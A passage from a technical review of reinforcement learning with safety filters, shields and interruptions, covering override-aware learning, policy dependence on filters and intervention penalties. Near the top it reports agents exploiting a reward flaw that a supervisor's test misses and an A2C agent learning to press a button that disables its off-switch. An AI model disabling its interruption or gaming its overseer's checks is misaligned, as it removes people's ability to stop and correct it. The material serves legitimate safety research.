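A policy that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa started near that level and got worse with training. Exploiting in reality earned 3 on the rare occasions when it succeeded, and the algorithms recorded the forced aborts under "abort". They therefore valued choosing reality at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while the policy actually earned −2.6.

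Empirical Sarsa did take the aborts into account when valuing the first choice, so it moved to the simulation, where nothing could override it. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which exploits the flaw in reality but not in the supervisor's test. They needed orders of magnitude more training data to find it.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms may be preferable here because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. That argument is reasonable for a closely supervised research prototype, but less persuasive for a delivery robot whose filter has to stop it hundreds of times a day.

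### The off switch and the whisky

Two older test environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) show a drawback of ignoring overrides. Both are small grids in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step.

In the off-switch world, the agent has to pass through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption by taking a detour to a button. In the whisky world, the agent earns a reward of 5 for drinking from a flask on the direct route to the goal, but then moves at random most of the time.

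Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms that use neural networks. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disables the off-switch, while Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, did not. In the whisky world, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with Sarsa's update rule learned to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt repeated the tests in 2021 with their four algorithms, using a smaller whisky grid. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa's result was less stable, because individual runs moved between strategies during training in the off-switch world.

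Both results occur because Q-learning ignores differences between the action the agent chooses and the one that is executed. Random stumbling and a supervisor's interruption both create such a difference. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal, so the whisky looks like 5 extra points. A robot trained this way wouldn't learn to tamper with its emergency stop, but it also wouldn't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

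### Which action goes into the record

All this assumes that the algorithm records the executed action. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code to do this, because when the interruption replaced "left" with "up", the original program would have recorded "left".

If the algorithm records the proposed action, the wall robot's log records a request to accelerate followed by a slowdown. The filter is then part of the environment, like friction, and even Q-learning learns that requesting acceleration near a wall slows the robot down.

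Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can use this to handle modifications differently. Designers could record the executed action when a supervisor intervenes, so that the learner ignores the off switch, and the proposed action when whisky or a damaged motor interferes, so that it learns to avoid the damage. This only works if the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the Simulation-Oversight supervisor, whose decision depends on what the policy would do in another state.

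In practice, most designers of safety layers have recorded the proposed action. Of the 21 general-purpose systems in the 2022 survey by Krasowski and colleagues, 15 recorded the proposed action, some of them with a penalty for interventions, and two recorded only the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that recording the proposed action suits on-policy algorithms, which need data from their current policy, and that recording the executed action may suit off-policy algorithms better.

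Later sources differ on which action the learner should train on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) states that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, and that the learner then in effect trains in an environment the filter keeps safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part of an algorithm that estimates values, on the executed action, because otherwise the critic credits outcomes to actions that never happened. Both approaches can work, but the first estimates the results of proposing an action, while the second estimates the results of executing it.

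An algorithm that records the executed action can still take overrides into account, because what it learns also depends on how it values the next state. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that trains its critic on executed actions but also passes the next action through the filter before valuing it. This resembles empirical Sarsa, so by Langlois and Everitt's analysis the system should learn to account for future overrides.

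The learner's behavior also depends on whether an intervention is recorded as the end of the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a human expert's emergency stop ended the episode but carried no penalty. The policy still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode cut off all further rewards, and that loss outweighed any other incentive. The same would apply to Q-learning, because the update drops its maximum term when an episode ends.

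### From tables to robots

Engineers usually train walking robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a neural network rather than a table. PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it makes the network's actions more likely if higher rewards followed them. Langlois and Everitt didn't prove anything about policy-gradient methods, but a short derivation gives a prediction for fixed safety layers.

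The probability of a whole training run is a product of three factors at each step:

π(proposed action | state) × G(executed action | state, proposed action) × P(next state | state, executed action)

G is the safety layer and P is the physics. The training algorithm can only change the parameters of π. If G doesn't depend on them, it drops out when one takes the gradient of the logarithm, and the rule for improving the policy is

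gradient = average over runs of the sum of ∇ log π(proposed action | state) × later reward

This is the ordinary policy gradient, computed from the proposed actions and the rewards of the filtered runs. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) includes a lemma for this case. *FAITH* likewise records the likelihood of the proposed action and the rewards of the filtered run for PPO.

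The formula seems to imply that a policy trained by PPO with a fixed safety layer will learn to adapt to the layer wherever that earns more reward, but this has not been proved for robots. The behavior of the A2C agent that pressed the off-switch button is consistent with this inference, though its environment had fewer than a hundred cells.

A learner can adapt to a safety layer without learning to avoid triggering it. At the wall robot's starting point, the barrier filter turns every request above −1.5 m/s² into exactly −1.5. All of those requests lead to the same reward, so training doesn't favor a gentle request over a reckless one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) identifies this as a reason learners get little information about how to avoid future interventions.

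*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives a stronger version for layers that take over whenever the machine enters certain states, whatever action the policy outputs. The overridden steps then contribute nothing to the gradient, but earlier steps still do, because the rewards that follow them include the effects of the override. A robot could therefore learn to avoid a stretch of floor where its filter slows it down, but learn nothing about how to behave there.

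The derivation fails if the layer responds to the policy itself and not just to its current request, because G then depends on the parameters of π. Langlois and Everitt tested an extreme case, a one-step choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in which the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies exploited this and averaged 0.55. The table-based algorithms all chose the first action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, had the lowest average, −0.54, and the paper doesn't explain its behaviour. Torque limits, thermal cutoffs and barrier filters don't depend on the policy's probabilities, so this failure shouldn't affect them.

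Q-learning can easily lose its indifference to being overridden outside small tabular problems. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow with one-step updates because the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step updates. A three-step update adds up the rewards that actually followed, including those that resulted from overrides. Many modern versions of deep Q-learning use multi-step updates.

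Hardwired layers also break a condition of the proofs. Q-learning converges to the values for an unfiltered world only if the machine keeps executing every action in every state, which is why Orseau and Armstrong kept the probability of interruption below 1. If a shield always blocks an action, the algorithm can't learn what that action does. A table would keep the action's starting value, while a neural network would estimate the value from similar actions. Krasowski and colleagues avoid this problem with masking, which takes the maximum over permitted actions only, but the values the algorithm learns then depend on the shield.

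Real robots also can't observe everything that determines an override. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the modified-action model to drones with incomplete information. Because an override in practice often lasts for many decisions, it also adds the probability that a supervisor hands back control after a given number of steps.

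The delay before a thermal cutoff acts also makes it harder for a learner to learn to avoid it. At a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, which both gridworld studies use, a reward one minute (3,000 decisions) ahead counts for less than a trillionth as much as an immediate one. Even an algorithm with every incentive to avoid the cutoff would, in practice, learn as if it weren't there.

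## Do policies trained with a safety layer come to depend on it?

Policies trained with a safety layer sometimes come to depend on it, because a filter that corrects unsafe actions can leave the policy with little incentive to learn safe ones. The largest test is the 2022 study by Hamilton and colleagues, who trained 880 policies.

### The 880-agent ablation

Hamilton and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In the first, the policy has to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, one in 2D and the other in 3D, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and has to dock with it. Docking succeeds if the spacecraft comes within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s, and arriving faster counts as a crash. The safety layer enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, and is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m.

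They trained with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that reuses old experience and favours varied actions. The docking tasks had four layer designs: a Simplex filter and a barrier filter, each with a safe set that came either from a formula or from simulating the backup controller. The pendulum had only the simulation-based Simplex filter. There were five ways of wiring the layer into training:

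- no layer and no penalty
- no layer, but a penalty for breaking a safety rule (docking only)
- a layer without a penalty
- a layer with an intervention penalty
- a layer without a penalty, with the executed action recorded in place of the proposed one

Hamilton and colleagues trained each of the resulting 88 combinations ten times, using different random seeds to vary the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. They then froze each policy and tested it in 100 episodes with the layer on and 100 with it off. They called a policy dependent if its reward and success dropped significantly without the layer.

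The table gives their main results, for PPO with the simulation-based Simplex filter.

| Task | Intervention penalty | Success, layer on | Success, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The 2D policies succeeded much less often without the layer, and training with the penalty only made the drop smaller. The 3D policies trained with the penalty succeeded as often without the layer as with it. When the layer was on, it intervened only about once in a thousand episodes, so these policies had learned to keep to the speed limit themselves.

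A drop in success without the layer shows that a policy needs it, but not that training with the layer created the need. In the same 2D experiments, policies that had never trained with a layer succeeded in 73% of episodes with it on and 27% with it off. They couldn't have learned to rely on it. They flew too fast, and the layer slowed them down. Policies trained with the unpenalised layer did no worse without it, succeeding in 34% of episodes. Policies trained without a layer but with a penalty for speeding reached 93%. In this case the layer doesn't seem to have made the policies lose the ability to brake. It kept them safe, but neither the layer nor the reward taught them to brake.

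### Chance and the design of the layer

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that chance determines whether a given policy becomes dependent on the layer, citing the large standard deviations in their results. The standard deviations of the success rates are weak evidence for this, because any yes-or-no outcome that averages 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47, even if all ten policies are equally good. Better evidence is in their appendix, which reports four separate groups of ten 2D policies trained using PPO with no layer and no penalty. When tested without a layer, the groups succeeded in 47%, 37%, 27% and 20% of episodes, although the paper describes no difference in how they were trained.

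A likely explanation is that the seed affects whether a policy happens to slow down by itself early in training. If it doesn't, the layer slows it down anyway, so learning to slow down would earn it little extra reward.

The layer's design also mattered. The next table covers PPO in 2D docking, and its last column gives the average number of steps per episode on which penalised policies broke the speed limit without the layer.

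| Layer during training | No penalty: on → off | With penalty: on → off | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, formula | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 1 |
| Simplex, simulation | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.46 | 148 |
| Barrier, formula | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 153 |
| Barrier, simulation | 0.96 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.77 | 156 |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the formula-based Simplex filter. They argue that it intervenes later than a barrier filter, so the policy can explore more and collect more varied data with fewer near-duplicates. The intervention counts fit this explanation. With the layer on, the formula-based barrier filter intervened on 199 of 512 steps in an average episode even for penalised policies, while the formula-based Simplex filter intervened on about 1 of 710.

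But acting late can't be the whole explanation, because the simulation-based Simplex filter also acts late and its policies became dependent in 2D. The unpenalised policies trained with the formula-based version kept docking without the layer, but they broke the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps. Even with the layer on, their average score was −22.5, and under the scoring rules only speeding could lower a score that much. The layer apparently wasn't holding them to the limit, so removing it made less difference. The penalised policies are better evidence for this design because they remained both successful and safe without the layer.

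The pendulum results are weak evidence against dependence. Hamilton and colleagues trained the PPO pendulum policies with a discount factor of zero, so each policy learned to maximise only its immediate reward, and a later fall or intervention couldn't affect what it learned. The reward is highest near upright, so maximising immediate reward is enough to keep the pendulum away from the limit. In the tests, the layer never intervened for these policies, whether or not they had trained with it. The SAC pendulum policies used a discount factor of 0.99 and showed almost no dependence either, so the task may just be easy.

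In the pendulum task, policies trained with PPO could still come to depend on the safety layer if the training algorithm recorded the executed action rather than the one the policy proposed. These policies needed 28 interventions per episode, and without the layer they lasted an average of only 65 of the 200 steps. This fits the advice of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action.

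Hamilton and colleagues also found dependence less often with SAC than with PPO. That comparison is hard to interpret because the SAC policies almost never docked, with or without the layer, so removing it could barely lower their success rate.

### Phasing a shield out

Removing a shield gradually might avoid any problems caused by removing it suddenly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this in six grid worlds where the policy can't see everything that matters. In one, a rover with a noisy position sensor must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. The shield keeps a list of every state the rover could be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them.

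Carr and colleagues trained the policies with the shield on for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or gradually lowered the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. As the shield faded, the policies could occasionally take a forbidden action and receive the negative reward for it. Training continued throughout, for 5,000 episodes in total.

With REINFORCE, the average number of violations during learning was 3,153 without a shield, 1,867 when the shield was switched off suddenly, and only 27 when it was faded out. After learning, the averages were 1,023, 502 and 5. A shield that stayed on allowed no violations. Policies trained with the fading shield earned about as much reward as policies that kept the shield.

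This is consistent with the docking results, because Hamilton and colleagues froze their policies before removing the layer, while Carr and colleagues let theirs keep learning. Carr and colleagues showed that a policy can unlearn its dependence if it gets some practice without the shield. That practice is risky, since a real rover might not survive 27 violations. They suggest the method for shields that are too strict, where entering some of the forbidden states is unfortunate but not dangerous.

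### Removal tests since 2024

The most extreme recent result comes from robot teams. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained policies using SAC with a barrier filter in the loop. When they ran the policies without the filter, 98% of episodes had collisions.

They give two reasons. First, as with the wall robot, many requested actions lead to the same executed action, so SAC can overvalue dangerous ones. Second, the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contains almost no examples of how to get out of one. Without the filter, the policy soon drifts into near-collisions.

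Their remedy addresses both problems. The policy learns only from actions that the robots actually executed, using an algorithm that never has to estimate the value of an untried action. It also learns to imitate the filter in artificial states where robots are close to, and moving towards, each other, walls or obstacles. Nobody has to drive a robot into these states, because the filter can calculate a safe action for any state it is given.

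Gadipudi and colleagues also proved how far imitation errors can matter. For robots that can set their velocity directly, suppose the unfiltered policy misses the barrier condition by at most ν at every step, and the condition's decay rate is γ. Then a robot that starts in the safe set always has

h ≥ −ν/γ

If the decay rate is 1 per second and the error is at most 0.05 m/s, the robot never goes more than 5 cm past the edge of the safe set, however long it runs. A buffer of more than 5 cm would therefore prevent every collision. But it is hard to know that the error stays that small in every state the robot will encounter.

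In simulation, policies with only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter, with up to three robots. Policies that received the full scene had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. The comparison method came from *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which used it to train a Unitree G1 to avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter at run time. The method combines a barrier filter with an extra reward for requesting safe actions. With local sensing, it led to collisions in at most 3% of episodes with one robot but in up to 44% with three. Yang and colleagues designed it for single robots, so the result with three doesn't undermine their findings.

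A policy can also finish training without depending on its safety layer. In *Learning When to Act*, the policy for a simulated 3D drone did not trigger its layer in any of the final tests, including those with the drone's mass 30% higher or lower, so removing the layer would have changed nothing under those conditions. The training reward had included a heavy penalty for interventions by the layer. The next section covers such penalties.

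### If the layer is never removed

Many designers don't see dependence as a problem. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that it doesn't matter as long as the filter stays on after training, which they assume it will. *FAITH* likewise deploys the policy and filter together, and it leaves safety out of the task reward so that the policy doesn't have to trade task performance against safety.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, gave this position a mathematical basis. They start from a Markov decision process with a set of failure states that the machine must never enter. A low probability of failure isn't enough; it has to be zero. The theorem then assumes a perfect filter φ, which takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action to execute. Within the maximal safe set, a perfect filter meets two conditions:

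- φ(s, a) is always a safe action, meaning one that is certain to keep the machine in the maximal safe set.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a. This makes the filter "least restrictive".

The filtered Markov decision process treats this filter as part of the world. Proposing an action has the consequences and the reward of the action that the filter returns:

P_φ(next state | s, a) = P(next state | s, φ(s, a))

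r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Oh and colleagues proved three things about learning in this filtered world:

- The machine never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the algorithm does.
- Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges here.
- If a policy comes within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered world, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that is always safe in the real one.

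The argument for the third result starts with a policy that proposes only safe actions. The filter leaves those actions unchanged, so the policy earns the same reward with or without it. The best reward achievable with the filter is therefore at least as high as the best reward achievable by a safe policy. It can't be higher, because the filter outputs only safe actions whatever the policy proposes, so the policy and filter together form a safe policy.

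The theorem does not require an optimal policy to be safe without the filter. The policy may request an unsafe action every time, as long as the filter is there to correct it.

The theorem requires the filter to leave every safe action unchanged, which is hard to meet. The wall robot's Simplex filter comes close, but the barrier filter with a decay rate of 1 per second does not, because it also blocks safe accelerations. A policy trained with that barrier filter could at best become optimal among policies that approach walls slowly. The theorem also requires that training starts inside the safe set and that the world and the filter stay the same over time.

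Oh and colleagues experimented with a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. They trained with SAC, using five seeds and two approximations of a perfect filter. Both used a learned fallback policy, which takes over when the filter rejects an action. One filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car ended in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

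The simulating filter had no violations in either task. The filter using the neural estimate had some, but fewer than plain SAC or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains under a limit on violations. Filtering didn't reduce the final reward. In the Circle task, policies trained with the simulating filter learned faster and got clearly higher rewards than the others, probably because high speed brings the car close to the wall and the filter prevented many crashes.

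### Competing robots

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended the theorem to two-player games, where an opponent can look for weaknesses. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. They proved that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe strategies. The guarantee doesn't cover opponents who are willing to play unsafely.

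The S2C method trains a safety filter first, then trains the task policy through the filter and keeps the filter on afterwards. Its test was a touchdown game in which two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots each try to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 m field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter is a pair of neural networks trained against a simulated adversary, so it isn't a hardwired layer in the strict sense.

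In a simulated tournament against eight other methods, S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided safety violations in 90%. The next best method won 56%. In trials against a human on a real field, a robot using S2C succeeded in seven of ten attempts as attacker and seven of ten as defender. The best alternative succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender, which is a small difference for ten trials each.

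Wu and colleagues also added the same filter to four methods that had trained without it. In the symmetric game described above, the filter made them up to 22 percentage points safer and changed their win rates by at most 7 points. In a second version with one attacker and one defender, three of the four won less often with the filter, and the strongest method's win rate fell from 68% to 46%. These results support training and deploying with the same filter, but the tournament didn't test how much the S2C policies depend on theirs, because it had no entry for S2C without the filter.

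### When the filter is imperfect or fails

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which would prevent every violation that starts from a safe position. S2C's safe rate was 90%, which shows how far a practical filter can be from that assumption. Wu and colleagues list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

A filter can block too much. In 3D docking, the simulation-based barrier filter of Hamilton and colleagues intervened on essentially every step, and PPO policies trained with it docked in 3% of episodes. Policies trained with a speeding penalty instead of the filter docked in 80% of episodes when run without it and in 3% when run with it. Training with the filter did not help because the filter itself almost always prevented docking.

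A filter can also make the opposite error and let an unsafe action through. This is a greater risk for a dependent policy because it outputs more unsafe actions. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe action in a thousand, at random. The unpenalised 2D docking policies needed 137 interventions per episode, so the filter would miss at least one unsafe action in about 13% of episodes. The penalised 3D policies needed one intervention per thousand episodes, so the filter would miss about one unsafe action per million episodes. Real misses are unlikely to be random, since a filter with a wrong model tends to fail repeatedly in the same situation, but a policy that relies more on the filter still has more chances to reach that situation.

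When the layer was removed in tests, the unpenalised 2D policies broke the speed limit on 148 of 176 steps, and the robot teams collided in 98% of episodes. These results indicate what would happen if the layer failed completely. A policy can protect the machine from such a failure only if it is safe without the layer.

Keeping the layer on permanently is also not always practical. The filter for robot teams needs the position and proposed action of every robot, and for 20 robots each calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time available between commands. The filter-free policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication. Gadipudi and colleagues removed the filter for that reason, and their results suggest that designers who expect to remove a filter should train the policy for its removal from the start.

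## Can a policy be trained to stay clear of the layer?

A policy can learn to avoid triggering its safety layer, and in several experiments it did so without getting worse at its task. The usual method is to penalize interventions during training, but a badly chosen penalty can ruin the policy or lead to more interventions.

Designers may want fewer interventions even if the layer stays in place. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) point out in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that sudden braking and high torques are uncomfortable for people and strain the hardware. A robot that has stopped completely also needs time to recover. If the policy keeps requesting something the filter forbids, the machine can oscillate at the boundary of the safe set, as the wall robot did with its unlatched Simplex filter.

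### Action aliasing

The main difficulty is that the reward often carries no information about how unsafe the learner's request was. At the wall robot's starting point, for example, the barrier filter changes requests of +1 and −1.4 m/s² both to −1.5, although the first is 2.5 m/s² too high and the second only 0.1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

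Suppose that the best acceleration at this moment is −1.8 m/s², and that the reward is minus the squared difference between −1.8 and the executed acceleration. The table shows what three requests earn without a penalty, with a constant penalty of 0.1 per intervention, and with a penalty equal to the square of the correction. (Authors usually call the last kind "proportional", although it grows with the square.)

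| Requested (m/s²) | Executed (m/s²) | No penalty | Constant penalty | Proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −1.5 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −6.34 |
| −1.4 | −1.5 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Training changes a policy in small steps. Without a penalty, requesting +0.9 instead of +1 doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't push the policy towards −1.8. A constant penalty makes safe requests more rewarding than unsafe ones, but the policy has to try a safe request by chance first. A policy that requests about −1.4 with some random variation probably will, while one that requests about +1 may not. With the proportional penalty, each small step towards a safe request increases the reward.

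If the robot could also accelerate sideways and the filter restricted only its forward motion, the learner would still find out which sideways accelerations worked. In a corner, where the filter could restrict both directions, the learner could lose feedback on both.

### Filters inside and outside the policy

Designers can treat a filter as part of the environment or build it into the policy as a final layer. In the first design, the critic estimates the value of each request. A perfect critic would give the same value to every request that leads to the same executed action, so it would give the policy no direction for improvement among those requests. Real critics are approximate, and their errors can happen to push the policy in the right direction.

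In the second design, the training algorithm works out how a small change in the request would change the executed action. For the wall robot,

executed action = min(request, −1.5)

The rate of change is zero for any request above −1.5, so the update from that state is also zero, no matter how good the critic is. With several motors, the gradient is zero only in the directions that the filter blocks.

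Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs, and that some algorithms, including A2C, make identical updates in both. These algorithms use randomised policies and a critic that values states rather than actions. The choice of design matters more for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy always gives the same output in the same state.

They tested this in four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. With TD3 and no remedy for aliasing, the two designs did about equally well on the pendulum. The built-in filter did worse in the other three tasks, with an average total reward of −66 against −49 on the drone, −51 against −34 in navigation, and −26 against −16 in the building.

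One remedy for the built-in filter is to penalize the distance between the requested and executed actions during training. This pulls requests to the edge of the safe set but no further, and it ignores the later consequences of a request. Markgraf and colleagues proposed training a second critic to predict future penalties, which can pull requests further inside the set.

The distance term worked better in navigation, where the best route passes close to the obstacles. It cut interventions from 82 to 42 per episode and raised the total reward from −51 to −26. The second critic worked better in the other three tasks. In every task, at least one of the two remedies matched or beat treating the filter as part of the environment and adding a penalty. However, training with a built-in filter took 3 to 12 times as long. It also requires a filter that the training software can differentiate, which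 rules out hardware such as a thermal cutoff in a motor driver.

### Tuning the penalty

A penalty works with any layer, because the designer only has to know when the layer intervened and, for a proportional penalty, by how much. The proportional version subtracts

w × ‖requested action − executed action‖²

from the reward at each step, where w is a weight the designer chooses. Markgraf and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 with the filter in the environment. Each cell in the next table gives interventions per episode, then total reward without the penalty. The best weight is the one with the highest reward.

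| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Best weight | Weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.01; −11.5 | 0.1: 0.03; −13.2 | 0; −45.5 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170; −177 | 0.5: 0.5; −24.6 | 39; −156 |
| Drone, TD3 | 194; −49.4 | 2: 46; −42.8 | 46; −42.8 |
| Drone, A2C | 200; −66.1 | 1: 64; −50.3 | 80; −51.5 |
| Navigation, TD3 | 84; −34.2 | 0.5: 80; −32.7 | 97; −48.1 |
| Navigation, A2C | 57; −19.5 | 0.1: 66; −22.0 | 100; −56.1 |
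| Building, TD3 | 17; −16.1 | 0.1: 3; −18.7 | 0; −20.9 |
| Building, A2C | 17; −14.1 | 2: 2; −13.4 | 2; −13.4 |

On the drone, the penalty cut interventions by more than two thirds and raised rewards with both TD3 and A2C. On the pendulum, it kept A2C from failing but hurt TD3, whose policies rarely triggered the filter even without the penalty.

In navigation, a high weight led to more interventions and a much lower reward. With A2C and a weight of 2, every test had exactly 100 interventions, which suggests that the filter was correcting every step. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing performance and safety when an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal. The form of the penalty may also matter, because it measures the size of corrections and not their number. A policy can therefore lower its penalty by making many slightly unsafe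 requests instead of a few very unsafe ones.

A constant penalty can be even harder to tune. In 2023, Thumm and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach the correct button among several while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the shield acted. At 0.1, the policy learned to put avoiding the shield ahead of the task, and its task performance dropped drastically.

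Penalties can also reduce oscillation. In their 2024 experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a small simulated drone, the Crazyflie 2.0, fly a figure of eight in a space 5% smaller than the figure, so it could never follow the whole path safely. They used PPO and a predictive filter, and found that penalising the squared size of the filter's correction worked best. They also started each training episode from a state that the filter could keep safe.

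The next table gives the total reward in the final tests, out of a maximum of 250, with and without the filter. The last column shows how abruptly the motor commands changed with the filter on.

| Training | With filter | Without filter | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
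| Filter, weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

A weight of 1 gave the highest reward, but the resulting policies could hardly follow the path without the filter. A weight of 10 lowered the reward by less than 2%, halved the abruptness and made the average reward the same with and without the filter. Even so, every version broke some limits when the filter was off, so an unchanged reward doesn't prove that a policy is safe without it.

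The benefit was smaller on a real Crazyflie, which flew each type of policy five times with the filter on. Policies trained with the filter and a weight of 1 averaged 316 out of a maximum of 375. Policies trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 264, but those trained with only a penalty for breaking limits averaged 312 and flew more smoothly. The main advantage of training with the filter was fewer violations during training, which matters most when training on real hardware.

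The filter itself can also be less jerky. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that minimising the filter's corrections over the next two steps, instead of just the next one, reduced oscillation for all their policies.

### Correcting the action earlier

Thumm and colleagues looked for a method that needed less tuning. In their system, each action from the policy lasts for several control steps. At every step, the shield checks whether the robot could take one more step and then stop before reaching any place an obstacle might be. If not, the shield carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. The robot can therefore brake hard partway through an action.

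Their two alternatives check the whole action, plus a stop at the end, before the robot starts moving:

- Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes the check.
- Proactive projection looks for a safe destination close to the one the policy requested. It draws a straight line from the robot to where the action and the stop would take it, and keeps the longest stretch that hits nothing.

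If neither finds a safe action, the robot carries out a neutral one, such as not accelerating. The original shield stays on underneath.

Projection and replacement were both tested on four navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated test environments, using ten random seeds. Projection greatly reduced emergency stops in all four tasks but earned slightly less reward than the shield alone. Replacement helped less, because random sampling often failed to find a safe action.

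The second test involved a six-jointed robot arm reaching for targets near a moving person. In simulation, the ordinary shield triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of the policy's steps. Replacement and projection both cut this to about 0.25%. This time replacement did not reduce performance, while projection reduced it slightly. On the real arm, Thumm and colleagues reported smoother movements and fewer interventions, but gave no figures.

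Thumm and colleagues also tried a constrained learning method that adjusts the penalty automatically to keep interventions below a limit. In Safety Gym, it earned less reward than projection. Near the person, even exhaustive tuning did not produce a policy that both did the task well and needed fewer stops.

The method changes actions in advance, which replaces an emergency stop with a gentler correction but is still an intervention. These results therefore don't show that the policies learned to stay clear of danger. The gentler correction avoids abrupt braking, but it doesn't prepare a policy to work without the layer.

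### Training for a machine without the layer

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method called SAILR for policies that will eventually run without the layer. Its layer compares the risk of the policy's action with the risk of the backup controller's action:

intervene if risk(policy's action) − risk(backup's action) > η

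Here risk is the estimated probability of failure if the machine takes the action and the backup controls it from then on, and η is a small threshold. The rule uses the difference between the two risks, called an advantage, so the layer doesn't intervene in states where the backup would be no safer than the policy.

When the layer intervenes, the backup takes over the real machine. In the training data, the episode ends there with a penalty of 1, so the policy also loses all later rewards, which ordinarily lie between 0 and 1 per step.

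Wagener and colleagues proved a limit on how much safety a policy can lose without the layer:

failure probability without the layer ≤ failure probability with the layer + ε/penalty

The failure probabilities give more weight to early steps, and ε is how far the policy falls short of the best possible total reward in the modified task. With a penalty of 1 and a shortfall of 0.05, removing the layer adds at most 5 percentage points to the failure probability. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward can be as high as 100. A shortfall of 1% of that, with the same penalty, raises the limit to 100 percentage points, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

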